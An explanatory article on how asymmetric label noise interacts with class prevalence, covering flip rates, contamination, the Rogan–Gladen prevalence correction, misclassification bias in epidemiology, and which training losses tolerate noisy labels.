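# Learning from noisy labels under class imbalance: how asymmetric label noise interacts with prevalence

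## What are label noise and prevalence, and how are they modelled?

Label noise is error in the class labels of a dataset. In supervised learning, a program called a classifier learns from labelled examples how to assign new cases to a class. When there are two classes, positive and negative, a true negative can be labelled positive, or a true positive can be labelled negative. These two errors rarely occur equally often. The harm each error does depends on prevalence, the share of cases that are truly positive, which is usually small in medical screening and fraud detection.

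*Classification in the Presence of Label Noise* (Frénay and Verleysen, 2014) lists four causes of label noise: labellers with too little information, mistakes by experts, subjective classes, and errors in data entry or transmission. It cites estimates that encoding errors affect about 5% of the entries in real-world databases when nobody takes special measures against them.

### True and recorded labels

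In a hypothetical set of screening records for 100,000 people, 1% have the disease, so the true labels are 1,000 ill (positive) and 99,000 healthy (negative). A learner sees only the recorded labels. In this example, a program assigned them by searching doctors' notes, which is a common way to build large medical datasets, according to Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026) in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*. The program misses some diagnoses and sometimes mistakes a suspected illness for a confirmed one. Each such error is called a flip. A flip changes the recorded label but not the true one, a distinction that Frénay and Verleysen are careful to keep.

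The prevalence, written π, is 1% here. Two flip rates describe the errors. The false-positive flip rate, a, is the probability that a truly negative case is labelled positive, here 2%. The false-negative flip rate, b, is the probability that a truly positive case is labelled negative, here 10%. Each is a rate within one true class, so a applies to the 99,000 healthy people and b to the 1,000 ill ones. On average, 1,980 healthy people are then recorded as ill and 100 ill people as healthy. This gives 2,880 recorded positives and a recorded prevalence of 2.88%, almost three times the true figure. Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, point out that this distortion is itself a problem in medicine, where studies often aim to measure how common a disease is.

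Contamination describes the same errors as shares of the recorded labels. c₊ is the share of recorded positives that are truly negative, and c₋ is the share of recorded negatives that are truly positive. In the example, c₊ is 69% and c₋ is about 0.1%. These differ so much from the flip rates of 2% and 10% because prevalence is low.

A single number, Youden's index, measures how well the labels separate the true classes:

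J = 1 − a − b

Here J is 0.88, the difference between the share of ill people with a positive label (90%) and the share of healthy people with one (2%). Perfect labels give J = 1. If b were 98% and a still 2%, ill and healthy people would be equally likely to have a positive label, so J would be zero and the labels would carry no information. A negative J means that ill people are less likely than healthy people to have a positive label.

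The overall share of wrong labels is a poor substitute for J when one class is rare. With a = 1% and b = 90%, fewer than 2% of the labels in the screening records are wrong, but nine in ten ill people are labelled healthy and J is only 0.09. Frénay and Verleysen note more generally that a small class can have hardly any correct labels even when the overall error rate is below one half.

### Models of how labels go wrong

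A noise model is an assumption about what the flip rate depends on. In the three common models, each record's label flips at random and independently of the others, so these models don't cover an adversary who chooses which labels to corrupt.

The simplest kind of label noise is symmetric noise. Every record has the same flip rate, so a = b, regardless of its true class or features (the facts a classifier may use, such as age, blood values or an image). For example, a clerk copying paper forms into a computer may occasionally hit the wrong key, for reasons unrelated to the patient. The flip rate has to stay below one half.

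Class-conditional noise allows a and b to differ, and researchers call it asymmetric when they do. Within each true class, the rate is still the same for everyone. *Binary classification with corrupted labels* (2021) gives the example of a diagnostic test whose false-positive and false-negative rates differ but do not vary with a patient's age or any other feature. Another standard example, from Frénay and Verleysen, is the case-control study, which compares patients with people thought to be healthy. Doctors may confirm the patients' disease by biopsy, but a biopsy is too invasive or expensive for the control group, who get a weaker test and so have less reliable labels.

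The usual requirement is that a + b be less than 1, or equivalently that J be positive. One of the two rates may therefore exceed one half if the other is small enough. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, argues that this is useful because some training methods use labels guessed by an earlier classifier, and on part of the data those guesses may be wrong more often than right.

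Both models leave out differences in how hard individual cases are to label. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) starts from this omission. Under instance-dependent noise, the flip rate varies with a case's features as well as its class. Zhu and colleagues note that a blurry X-ray is more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one. In the screening records, people with an early, mild form of the disease would have a higher b than people with an obvious one. Frénay and Verleysen also expect worse labels for unusual cases, because the expert has seen few like them.

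Instance-dependent noise is the most general of the three. Class-conditional noise is the special case in which the features don't affect the flip rate, and symmetric noise is the special case of class-conditional noise in which the two classes have the same rate. If the flip rate could take any value for any case, a learner could infer nothing about the true labels from the noisy ones, so theorists add limits. Massart noise, as Diochnos describes it, keeps every case's flip rate at or below a fixed ceiling that is less than one half. Tsybakov noise lets the rate come arbitrarily close to one half, provided that few cases have rates near one half. Zhu and colleagues instead require the two flip rates to sum to less than 1 for every possible set of features.

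### Where the models came from

Angluin and Laird (1988) introduced symmetric noise to learning theory in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, and Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, credits them with the first treatment of it in that field. They called it the Classification Noise Process; later writers mostly call it random classification noise. Their example is a customs official who has to learn to recognise smugglers by sight. During training, colleagues search every traveller thoroughly, and the result of the search is the label. Occasionally a search misses a smuggler's contraband, or finds contraband that somebody else has hidden in an innocent traveller's luggage. Smugglers and innocent travellers are equally likely to be mislabelled, and each traveller's label is wrong independently of the others. The noise affects only the labels, so the mix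 of travellers stays the same.

Angluin and Laird required the noise rate to be below one half. At one half the labels contain no information, and above it they match the opposite of the target class better than the class itself. They proved that below one half, a learner with enough examples can learn the class by picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. The number of examples needed grows as the noise rate approaches one half.

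They also saw that this does not carry over to errors that depend on the case, a possibility that the statistician Vladimir Vapnik had considered in 1982. Their counterexample, recast here in customs terms, has two kinds of traveller, both of them smugglers. The first kind makes up 10% of arrivals, and searches get 60% of them wrong; the second makes up 90%, and searches get 48% of them wrong. The average error rate is 49.2%, still under one half, and this is also how often the true rule, that everybody smuggles, disagrees with the labels. The false rule that only the second kind smuggles disagrees with 47.2% of the labels, so a learner that minimises disagreements will choose it.

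Learning theorists began to model unequal rates for the two classes about a decade later. In *PAC Learning with Constant-Partition Classification Noise and Applications to Decision Tree Induction*, Decatur (1997) divided the data into a fixed number of regions, each with its own flip rate, and gave differing rates of false positives and false negatives as one example. In statistics, Peter Lachenbruch had written about misclassified training samples in 1966 and, according to Frénay and Verleysen, used a separate error rate for each class.

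The current two-rate model is usually credited to Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*. They wanted to recognise the home pages of university courses from two sources, the words on the page and the words in links to it. In their method, a rough classifier for one source supplies labels for the other. Such a classifier need not err equally often on both classes, and it may be wrong most of the time on one of them. Decatur's results required each rate to be below one half, so Blum and Mitchell used the weaker condition that the two rates sum to less than one. Their proof reduces the problem to symmetric noise by having the learner flip a random share of the labels recorded as one class until both true classes have the same flip rate.

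### Class probability, thresholds and measures of error

A case's features rarely determine its true class. The class probability, η, is the probability that a case with given features is truly positive. If 30% of all 60-year-olds with a certain blood value have the disease, η is 0.3 for each of them. This uncertainty exists even when every record is correct, because the other 70% are healthy. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) therefore reserves the word "noise" for the further uncertainty that labelling adds. The noisy class probability is the same quantity for recorded labels, here the share of these 60-year-olds recorded as positive.

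Most classifiers produce a score, often an estimate of η, and label a case positive if its score is at or above a decision threshold and negative if it is below. If the scores equal η, a threshold of one half gives the fewest mistakes. When a disease is rare, few people may score as high as one half, and a screening programme will set a lower threshold if missing ill people is worse than calling back some healthy ones.

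Suppose that, at some threshold, a classifier flags 800 of the 1,000 ill people and 4,950 of the 99,000 healthy ones. Its error rate is 20% on the positive class and 5% on the negative class. These rates measure the classifier's errors, whereas flip rates measure errors in the labels. Recall is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier flags, here 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, here 800 of 5,750, or about 14%. Balanced error is the mean of the error rates on the two classes, here 12.5%, and gives the 1,000 ill people as much weight as the 99,000 healthy ones. AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, and it equals 1 for a perfect ranking and one half for random scores.

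Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is 94.9% for this classifier. A program that declares everybody healthy reaches 99%, yet it finds no ill person, so its recall is zero and its balanced error is 50%, no better than a coin toss. Its accuracy is higher because accuracy weights each class by its size, and at a prevalence of 1% the healthy class has 99% of the weight.

An error rate therefore means little without a baseline, the error rate from always predicting the more common class. Blum and Mitchell reported a baseline of 22%, because course pages made up 22% of their data and always answering "negative" misclassified all of them. Ordinary training on a dozen labelled pages gave an error rate of 11.1%, and their own method gave 5.0%. In the screening records, an error rate of 5.0% would be five times the baseline.

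### Clashing symbols

The literature has no common notation, and some of the differences can mislead readers. Zhu and colleagues use ρ₊ for the rate at which positive examples are mislabelled as negative. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of the automatic verifiers that mark a language model's answers right or wrong during training, uses ρ⁺ for the opposite error, the false-positive rate. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), on the same kind of training, identifies each error rate by its subscript, but uses p for the share of bad answers, which is one minus the prevalence of good answers. *Intelligence, physics and information* (2020) uses π₁ and π₀ for contamination. Some writers use η for the class probability, while others, including Diochnos, use it for the noise rate.

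| Source | False-positive flip rate (a) | False-negative flip rate (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Blum and Mitchell | β | α |
| Diochnos | η₋ | η₊ |
| Zhu and colleagues | ρ₋ | ρ₊ |
| *Intelligence, physics and information* | ρ₀ | ρ₁ |
| Gupta and Joshi | ρ⁺ | ρ⁻ |
| *Rate or Fate?* | δ_FP | δ_FN |

The names for these models also vary. Frénay and Verleysen call the three models "noisy completely at random", "noisy at random" and "noisy not at random". Diochnos uses the same terms but classes random instance-dependent noise as "noisy at random" and reserves "noisy not at random" for adversarial noise. Medical writers call error differential when the flip rate depends on the features and nondifferential otherwise.

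From here on, a and b have the meanings given above, even when a source uses different symbols. Swapping them leaves J unchanged, since J depends only on their sum, but it changes nearly everything else. In the screening records, a "ρ₊ of 10%" can mean 100 overlooked patients or 9,900 healthy people with a positive label, depending on the convention.

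## Why do the same flip rates do more damage when one class is rare?

In the screening records, where 1% of people are ill, a false-positive flip rate of 2% meant that 69% of the positive labels belonged to healthy people. At the same flip rate, this contamination increases as the disease gets rarer, and it affects anyone who uses the labels.

### From flip rates to contamination

Bayes' rule turns the probability of a label given the true class into the probability of the true class given the label. A randomly chosen record belongs to a truly negative case with probability 1 − π, and such a case gets a positive label with probability a. Wrong positives therefore make up a(1 − π) of all records. By the same reasoning, correct positives make up (1 − b)π. Contamination is the wrong part divided by the total:

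c₊ = a(1 − π) / [a(1 − π) + (1 − b)π]

Among the recorded negatives, the wrong part consists of missed positives, bπ, and the correct part is (1 − a)(1 − π):

c₋ = bπ / [bπ + (1 − a)(1 − π)]

Medical papers usually report rates of correct results instead of error rates. Their sensitivity is 1 − b, their specificity is 1 − a, and their positive and negative predictive values are 1 − c₊ and 1 − c₋. *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias* (Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru, 2022) also gives the rule in odds, which makes the role of prevalence easier to see. The odds that a positive label is right are the odds of disease in the population multiplied by the positive likelihood ratio, (1 − b)/a. With a = b = 10%, this ratio is 9. If half the population is ill, odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1. If 1% is ill, odds of 1 to 99 become only 1 to 11, so eleven in twelve positive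 labels are wrong.

The table applies this symmetric noise, a = b = 10%, to 100,000 people at three levels of prevalence.

| True prevalence (π) | False positives | False negatives | c₊ | c₋ | Recorded prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 1.2% | 18% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 100 | 91.7% | 0.11% | 10.8% |

One label in ten is wrong in every row, but at 1% prevalence the recorded negatives are almost clean, while the recorded positives are mostly healthy people. Even if every ill person were recorded as positive (b = 0), c₊ would still be 90.8%. To bring c₊ down to 10%, a would have to fall from 10% to about 0.1%.

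A quality check on one population can therefore also mislead in another. Suppose a validation study finds that 80% of a labelling program's positive labels are right, in a sample where 5% of people have the disease. The odds formula then gives a likelihood ratio of 76. In a database where only 1% have the disease, about 43% of the program's positive labels would be right. Ii and colleagues point out that this calculation requires the program's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both populations, which a researcher has to justify case by case.

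Some machine-learning papers start from c₊ and c₋ instead of the flip rates. They treat the recorded positives as a mixture of true positives and true negatives in the proportions 1 − c₊ and c₊, and do the same for the recorded negatives. *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* (2018) traces this "mutual contamination" model to work from 2013 and describes class-conditional noise as a strict special case of it. With class-conditional flips, π, a and b determine the recorded prevalence. In the contamination model, the recorded prevalence can take any value, because the people collecting the data may have chosen how many records of each label to include.

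Such a choice changes the flip rates and can by itself make symmetric noise strongly asymmetric. Suppose a researcher builds a balanced dataset from the bottom row of the table by keeping all 10,800 records with a positive label and drawing 10,800 with a negative label. c₊ and c₋ do not change, but in the new dataset 48% of the truly negative cases have a positive label and only 1.3% of the truly positive cases have a negative one.

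### Numerous errors and harmful errors

False positives outnumber false negatives when

a(1 − π) > bπ

or, after rearranging, when π is below a/(a + b). If the two flip rates are equal, the dividing line is a prevalence of one half. At a prevalence of 1%, b has to be 99 times as large as a before the missed cases catch up. In the screening records, where b is five times a, false positives are the more common error at any prevalence below about 17%.

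On the dividing line, the errors cancel in the total. Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, give an example with a = 10% and b = 30%. If 25% of patients have the disease, the records miss 7.5% of all patients and wrongly add another 7.5%. The recorded prevalence is therefore also 25%, even though many of the patients recorded as having the disease don't have it. At a true prevalence of 10%, the same error rates give a recorded prevalence of 16%.

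The number of errors of each kind doesn't determine which kind does more harm. Suppose the screening program had a = 1% and b = 50%. It would produce 990 false positives and 500 false negatives. The false negatives would be only 0.5% of all records and about 0.5% of the recorded negatives (c₋), but they would be half of all the ill people. If 20 of the 1,000 ill people had an unusual form of the disease, a learner would see only about ten of them with the right label, and adding more healthy records could not replace the other ten. A hospital that used the labels to call patients in for treatment would fail to call in half of the ill people and would schedule 990 unnecessary appointments. Which is worse depends on the disease and the treatment.

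### Estimating the true prevalence

The recorded prevalence is the sum of the correct and the wrong positives:

(1 − b)π + a(1 − π) = a + Jπ

As π rises from 0 to 1, the recorded prevalence changes linearly from a to 1 − b. Its minimum is a, the false-positive flip rate, which it reaches when nobody is ill. This is why, in the table, a tenfold fall in true prevalence from 10% to 1% lowers the recorded prevalence only from 18% to 10.8%.

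Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence and gave the necessary adjustment. Solving the equation above for π gives what epidemiologists now call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

estimated π = (recorded prevalence − a) / J

In the screening records, subtracting the floor of 2% from 2.88% leaves 0.88%, and dividing by a J of 0.88 recovers the true 1%.

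The adjustment requires values for a and b, which have to be found separately. Walter and Irwig (1988) observe in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* that with one label per person, there is only one number, the share of positives, from which to estimate three unknowns, a, b and the true prevalence. Researchers therefore usually run a validation study, which compares some of the labels with a more reliable reference, or try to estimate the rates from the noisy data. The validation results also have to hold for the population in the main study. The adjustment fails if J is zero, because the recorded prevalence then equals a whatever the true prevalence is.

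Even when these conditions hold, the estimate is very sensitive to small errors in a if the disease is rare. With a = b = 10% and a recorded prevalence of 10.8%, the estimate is (10.8% − 10%)/0.8, or 1%. If a is really 10.5%, it falls to about 0.4%. If a is 10.8%, it is zero, and at 12% the formula returns a negative prevalence. An error in b matters far less: raising b from 10% to 20% moves the estimate only from 1% to 1.14%. A small error in a shifts the estimate by (1 − π)/J times the size of the error, while the multiplier for b is π/J. At a prevalence of 1%, an error in a therefore shifts the estimate 99 times as much as an equally small error in b.

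If J is positive, the recorded prevalence has to lie between a and 1 − b, apart from chance variation in small samples. A value outside that range gives an impossible result, which shows that the assumed rates don't fit the data, perhaps because the validation study covered a different kind of patient.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an HIV survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test was positive for 208 of 221 infected women and negative for 31 of 32 uninfected women. Adjusting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Rogan and Gladen's formula adds the variance from the survey and from each of the two validation groups, and about four-fifths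 of the total here comes from the 32 uninfected women. The estimate would have been 5.7% if none of them had tested positive and about −1% if two had.

The same weakness caused a public dispute early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A study in Santa Clara County, California, found 50 positive antibody tests among 3,330 people, or 1.5%. In the validation data, 2 of 401 known negatives had tested positive, so the estimated false-positive rate a is 0.5% and the Rogan–Gladen estimate of prevalence is about 1.1%. But 401 people are too few to estimate such a small rate precisely. Toulis (2020) notes in *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* that standard 95% confidence intervals for a reach up to 1.8% or 1.9%, and that a false-positive rate of 1.5% would produce about 50 positives even if no one in the study had ever been infected.

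Toulis tested combinations of prevalence and error rates and kept those under which the observed counts were reasonably likely. For the California studies, this left a prevalence between 0% and 2%. If a was close to 0.5%, the range narrowed to between 0.7% and 1.5%. A study in New York State, where far more people had caught the virus, gave 13% to 17%, well above any plausible floor.

*Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) reanalysed the Santa Clara data and reached a similar view. Its probability curve for the prevalence has a second peak at zero, because the positives may all have been false. A common shortcut approximates the uncertainty from the curve near the best estimate, so it can miss that peak and make the result look too precise.

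Correcting a prevalence estimate therefore does not always improve it. In the HIV survey, the adjustment removed a bias but more than doubled the standard error, from about 1.5 points. The epidemiologist Matthias Greiner found in a 2003 analysis that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one (cited in Fiedler, 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*).

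### Rare outcomes in epidemiology

Epidemiologists often compare two groups, usually using the risk ratio, which is the risk of disease in one group divided by the risk in the other. The two kinds of error affect this ratio very differently. Suppose 2% of people exposed to a chemical develop a disease, compared with 1% of unexposed people, so the true ratio is 2. The table shows what a large study would find if its records contained errors at the same rates in both groups.

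| Errors in the records | Recorded risk, exposed | Recorded risk, unexposed | Recorded risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00% | 1.00% | 2.00 |
| b = 30%, a = 0 | 1.40% | 0.70% | 2.00 |
| a = 1%, b = 0 | 2.98% | 1.99% | 1.50 |
| a = 1%, b = 30% | 2.38% | 1.69% | 1.41 |

Missing 30% of the cases shrinks both risks by the same factor, which cancels when one divides them. False positives add nearly the same amount to both risks, about one percentage point, and that pulls the ratio towards 1. Ii and colleagues give a closed formula for the distortion. Rewritten in terms of a and J, with R for the true ratio and π₀ for the true risk in the unexposed group, it is

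recorded ratio = R − (R − 1) × a/(a + Jπ₀)

The fraction at the end is the floor's share of the recorded risk in the unexposed group. In the third row, the floor is 1% out of a recorded 1.99%, so about half of the excess risk disappears. If the true risks were 20% and 10%, the same false-positive rate would remove only 9% of the excess, leaving a ratio of 1.91.

Copeland, Checkoway and colleagues published curves of this kind in 1977. *Example of Misclassification Bias*, Martin's teaching page based on their paper, shows that a study can miss 30% of the cases and still report the correct ratio if it has no false positives. Small losses of specificity distort the ratio a lot, and more so when the outcome is rarer. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* works out a case with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, where risks of 10% and 5% turn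 a true ratio of 2 into 1.46. When the risks are 5% and 2.5%, the formula gives about 1.3.

Martin concludes that researchers who turn a continuous measurement into a diagnosis should choose a cutoff with very high specificity. That protects the ratio, but the study still misses some cases, and having fewer recorded cases reduces its power, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference. With true risks of 2% and 1%, a study that misses 30% of the cases needs roughly 40% more participants to measure the difference in risk as reliably. A study with a 1% false-positive rate needs about two-thirds more, and its ratio is biased as well. Quade, Lachenbruch and colleagues (1980), in *Effects of misclassifications on statistical inferences in epidemiology*, warned that low sensitivity and specificity can have a "catastrophic effect" on the power to detect a change in a rate.

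These results on the risk ratio all require nondifferential errors, meaning that a and b are the same in both groups. If the false-positive rate a differs between groups, it can make groups with equal risk appear to differ. Suppose both groups have a true risk of 1%, and a is 2% in one and 1% in the other. The recorded risks are then 2.98% and 1.99%, a ratio of 1.5. The same one-point difference in b would give a ratio of 1.01. *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference* (Goldberg, 1975) examined error levels that occur in medical screening and found that false positives caused most of the bias, particularly through the difference in their rate between the two groups.

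Large differences in b can still matter. *Information bias*, a chapter on measurement error from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, gives the example of firefighters. Many prostate cancers go undiagnosed, and autopsies found unsuspected ones in 5% of men under 30, rising to 59% of men over 79. Firefighters probably undergo more medical screening than other men, so doctors would find more of their cancers, and the records could show a raised risk even if the job had no effect. The agency generally expects equal error rates to bias a result towards no effect, though a single study can err away from no effect by chance. It expects unequal rates to bias a result in either direction.

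In *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, Eusebi, Speybroeck and colleagues (2023) simulated both situations for studies of 10,000 people. They measured the effect of vaccination by the odds ratio, which compares the odds of infection in the two groups instead of the risks. When the test had no false positives and missed the same share of infections in both groups, the odds ratio was 1% to 3% too high. When it had no false positives but unequal sensitivity, the odds ratio was 9% too high if the test was better at detecting infections in vaccinated people and 4% too low if it was worse. At 99% specificity, the odds ratio was 8% to 38% too high across all scenarios, which understated the vaccine's benefit. The false positives probably had such a large effect because infections were rare among the vaccinated. With 20% of the unvaccinated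 infected and a true odds ratio of 0.1, only about 2.4% of the vaccinated were infected.

Nobody knows for certain that the error rates are equal, because validation studies are expensive and therefore small. Goldstein and colleagues argue that, given this uncertainty, assuming unequal rates is the most defensible default. A researcher can allow for unequal rates by applying the Rogan–Gladen estimator to each group with its own a and b, but each group then needs its own validation data.

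The shortcut of sharing one set of error rates has recently spread to language model evaluation, where another model, the judge, often marks answers right or wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the Rogan–Gladen estimator for estimating the true share of correct answers from the judge's marks. Fiedler tested the effect of measuring the judge's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another's. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch in error rates. In one of the biology comparisons with shared error rates, the corrected result favored the wrong model with high confidence.

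## When can a learner ignore the noise?

The Rogan–Gladen estimator needs values for a and b to correct a count of positive labels. A classifier sometimes needs no correction, because training on partly wrong labels can lead to the same decisions about new cases as training on the true labels. Whether this happens depends on the two flip rates, the decision threshold and the training method.

### How flips move the threshold

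The formula for the recorded prevalence, a + Jπ, also holds within a group of people with identical features. The share of them who are truly ill is η instead of π, and the share with a positive label is the noisy class probability:

noisy η = a + Jη

If J is positive, noisy η rises with η, so class-conditional noise does not change how examples are ranked. It only compresses the range, from 0 to 1 down to a to 1 − b. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2018) therefore observe in *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* that the best classifiers for the noisy and true labels differ only in the threshold they apply to η.

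A threshold t on the true class probability corresponds to a threshold of a + Jt on the noisy class probability. For t = 1/2, the noisy threshold is (1 + a − b)/2. The familiar result that symmetric noise is harmless follows from setting a = b, which makes the noisy threshold 1/2 as well. A classifier that cuts the noisy class probability at 1/2 then makes the same decisions it would have made with clean labels.

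A learner can ignore symmetric noise only when the decision threshold is one half. Symmetric noise at rate a moves a threshold t by a(1 − 2t), so thresholds below one half, which rare classes usually need, have to go up. For example, if missing an ill person is nine times as bad as calling back a healthy one, the best threshold on clean scores is 10%. If 10% of the labels in each class are flipped, the best threshold on noisy scores is 18%. A clinic that kept the 10% threshold would call back everybody, because the noisy class probability never falls below 10%.

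| a | b | Noisy equivalent of a true threshold of 50% | Noisy equivalent of a true threshold of 10% | True equivalent of a noisy threshold of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 18% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 26% | 50% |
| 2% | 10% | 46% | 10.8% | 54.5% |
| 30% | 10% | 60% | 36% | 33% |
| 0% | 50% | 25% | 5% | 100% |

In the bottom row, an extreme case, no healthy person has a positive label and half of the ill people have a negative one. Noisy η is then η/2, so someone with a 99% probability of being ill has a noisy class probability of 49.5%. A classifier with a threshold of one half will never predict the positive class unless illness is certain. The labels are still quite informative, since J is 0.5 and every positive label is correct. A threshold of 25% would restore all the correct decisions.

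The shift in the threshold does not depend on prevalence, but the resulting loss of recall does. Suppose a blood value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −1 in healthy people and +1 in ill people. If half the population is ill, the most accurate rule flags values above 0 and finds 84% of the ill. If a is 0, b is 40% and the learner keeps its threshold of one half, the cutoff moves to 0.80 and recall falls to 58%. If only 10% of people are ill, the most accurate cutoff is 1.10, with a recall of 46%. The same noise moves that cutoff to 1.90, and recall falls to 18%. The learner therefore misses about three in ten of the cases it would otherwise have detected when half the population is ill, and about six in ten when 10% are.

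### What the harmlessness result assumes

Training usually means minimising a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is for a given label. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Take a classifier whose true error rate is R. Where it is right, a symmetric flip makes it disagree with the label with probability a. Where it is wrong, it disagrees unless a flip happens to hide the mistake. Its rate of disagreement with the noisy labels is therefore

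(1 − R)a + R(1 − a) = a + (1 − 2a)R

Since a is below one half, a classifier with fewer true errors also has fewer disagreements with the noisy labels, so the noise preserves the ranking of all classifiers.

A learner can safely ignore symmetric noise in two ways. It can minimise the 0-1 loss with any class of models, or it can minimise another suitable loss with a model class rich enough to represent the noisy class probability, then cut the result at one half. Either way, it needs enough data for the random flips to average out. Many practical methods do neither, because minimising the 0-1 loss is computationally hard and simple models are convenient. They minimise a smoother loss over a restricted class, such as linear classifiers, which separate the two classes by a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

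Even the 0-1 loss is not robust to unequal flip rates. The disagreement rate then weights each false positive by 1 − 2a and each false negative by 1 − 2b. At b = 50%, missing an ill person adds nothing to the disagreement rate, which also explains why the classifier in the extreme case flags nobody. When b is above 50%, missing ill people lowers the disagreement rate, even though J may still be positive.

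### Losses that tolerate symmetric noise

Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, call a method noise-tolerant if its classifier has the same true accuracy after training on noisy labels as after training on clean ones. They proved that minimising the 0-1 loss tolerates symmetric noise. Least squares, which minimises the squared difference between score and label, also tolerates it when fitting a linear classifier. With labels coded as +1 and −1, flipping each label with probability a < 1/2 multiplies every coefficient by 1 − 2a, so no score changes sign.

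Three other popular losses failed on an example with three points, negatives at 5 and 10 and a positive at 11. With clean labels, each method puts its cut between 10 and 11. With 30% symmetric noise, the exponential loss, which AdaBoost minimises, moves the cut from 10.5 to 8.3. The log loss of logistic regression moves it to 9.9, and the hinge loss of the support vector machine (SVM) moves it to 8.0. Each method now misclassifies the negative at 10. This error comes mostly from the point at 5, which is so far from the correct cut that its wrong labels add a large loss, which the learner can reduce by moving the cut towards that point. The 0-1 loss adds the same amount for a wrong label at any distance from the cut.

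Manwani and Sastry saw the same pattern when they used linear classifiers to separate one species from the other two in the Iris data, a set of flower measurements. They flipped 30% of the training labels and scored the results against the original ones. Accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.1% for an algorithm that minimizes the 0-1 loss, from 92.7% to 90.1% for least squares, from 98.7% to 90.1% for logistic regression, and from 98.7% to 83.7% for the SVM. Least squares lost less accuracy than logistic regression and the SVM, but it was less accurate than both when trained on clean labels.

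A stronger negative result concerns boosting, which builds a classifier as a weighted vote of many simple rules. AdaBoost and its relatives choose the weights by minimising a convex potential, an upward-curving function that falls towards zero as the vote for the recorded label gets more decisive. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, proved that for any such booster and any nonzero rate of symmetric noise, there is a simple dataset that the booster can learn with clean labels but on which it achieves only 50% accuracy with noisy ones. Stopping training early or limiting the weights does not prevent this.

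In one example, the data lie at only three places in the plane, and every true label is positive. One point is at (1, 0), and the other three are close to the origin, with one at (γ, 5γ) and two at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small positive number. The score of a point (x, y) is w₁x + w₂y, and the learner chooses the two weights. With clean labels, it can make w₁ very large, which gives every point a high positive score. With noise, some copies of the point at (1, 0) have negative labels, and a high score there means a large loss on them, so w₁ has to stay moderate. The points near the origin then have scores close to zero, and only w₂ can raise them. Each unit of w₂ adds 5γ to the score of the upper point and subtracts γ from the score of each lower point, so the total score rises by 3γ. The learner therefore keeps raising w₂ until the lower points, which are half of the data, have negative scores.

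Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, traced the failure to the linear model class rather than the convex loss, the cause given in many other papers. At each of the three places, most of the noisy labels are positive, so a model that could score each place separately would classify all three correctly. They designed a booster that also minimises a convex loss but can build decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers as well as linear ones. On the same data, it fails with linear classifiers and finds the best classifier with the others, whatever the noise rate. This supports the second way to be safe, but in their analysis the learner trains on the whole domain, so the result does not show how well a rich model generalises from a noisy sample.

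For learners that have to keep a simple model, there is a condition on the loss. Write ℓ(+, v) for the loss of a score v when the label is positive and ℓ(−, v) for the loss when it is negative. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, studied losses for which the two always add up to the same constant:

ℓ(+, v) + ℓ(−, v) = C

Under symmetric noise, the expected loss on a true positive is (1 − a)ℓ(+, v) + aℓ(−, v). If ℓ(+, v) + ℓ(−, v) = C, this equals (1 − 2a)ℓ(+, v) + aC, which is the clean loss rescaled and shifted by a constant. The same holds for true negatives. The noise therefore preserves the order of all classifiers, as it does for the 0-1 loss, which also meets this condition.

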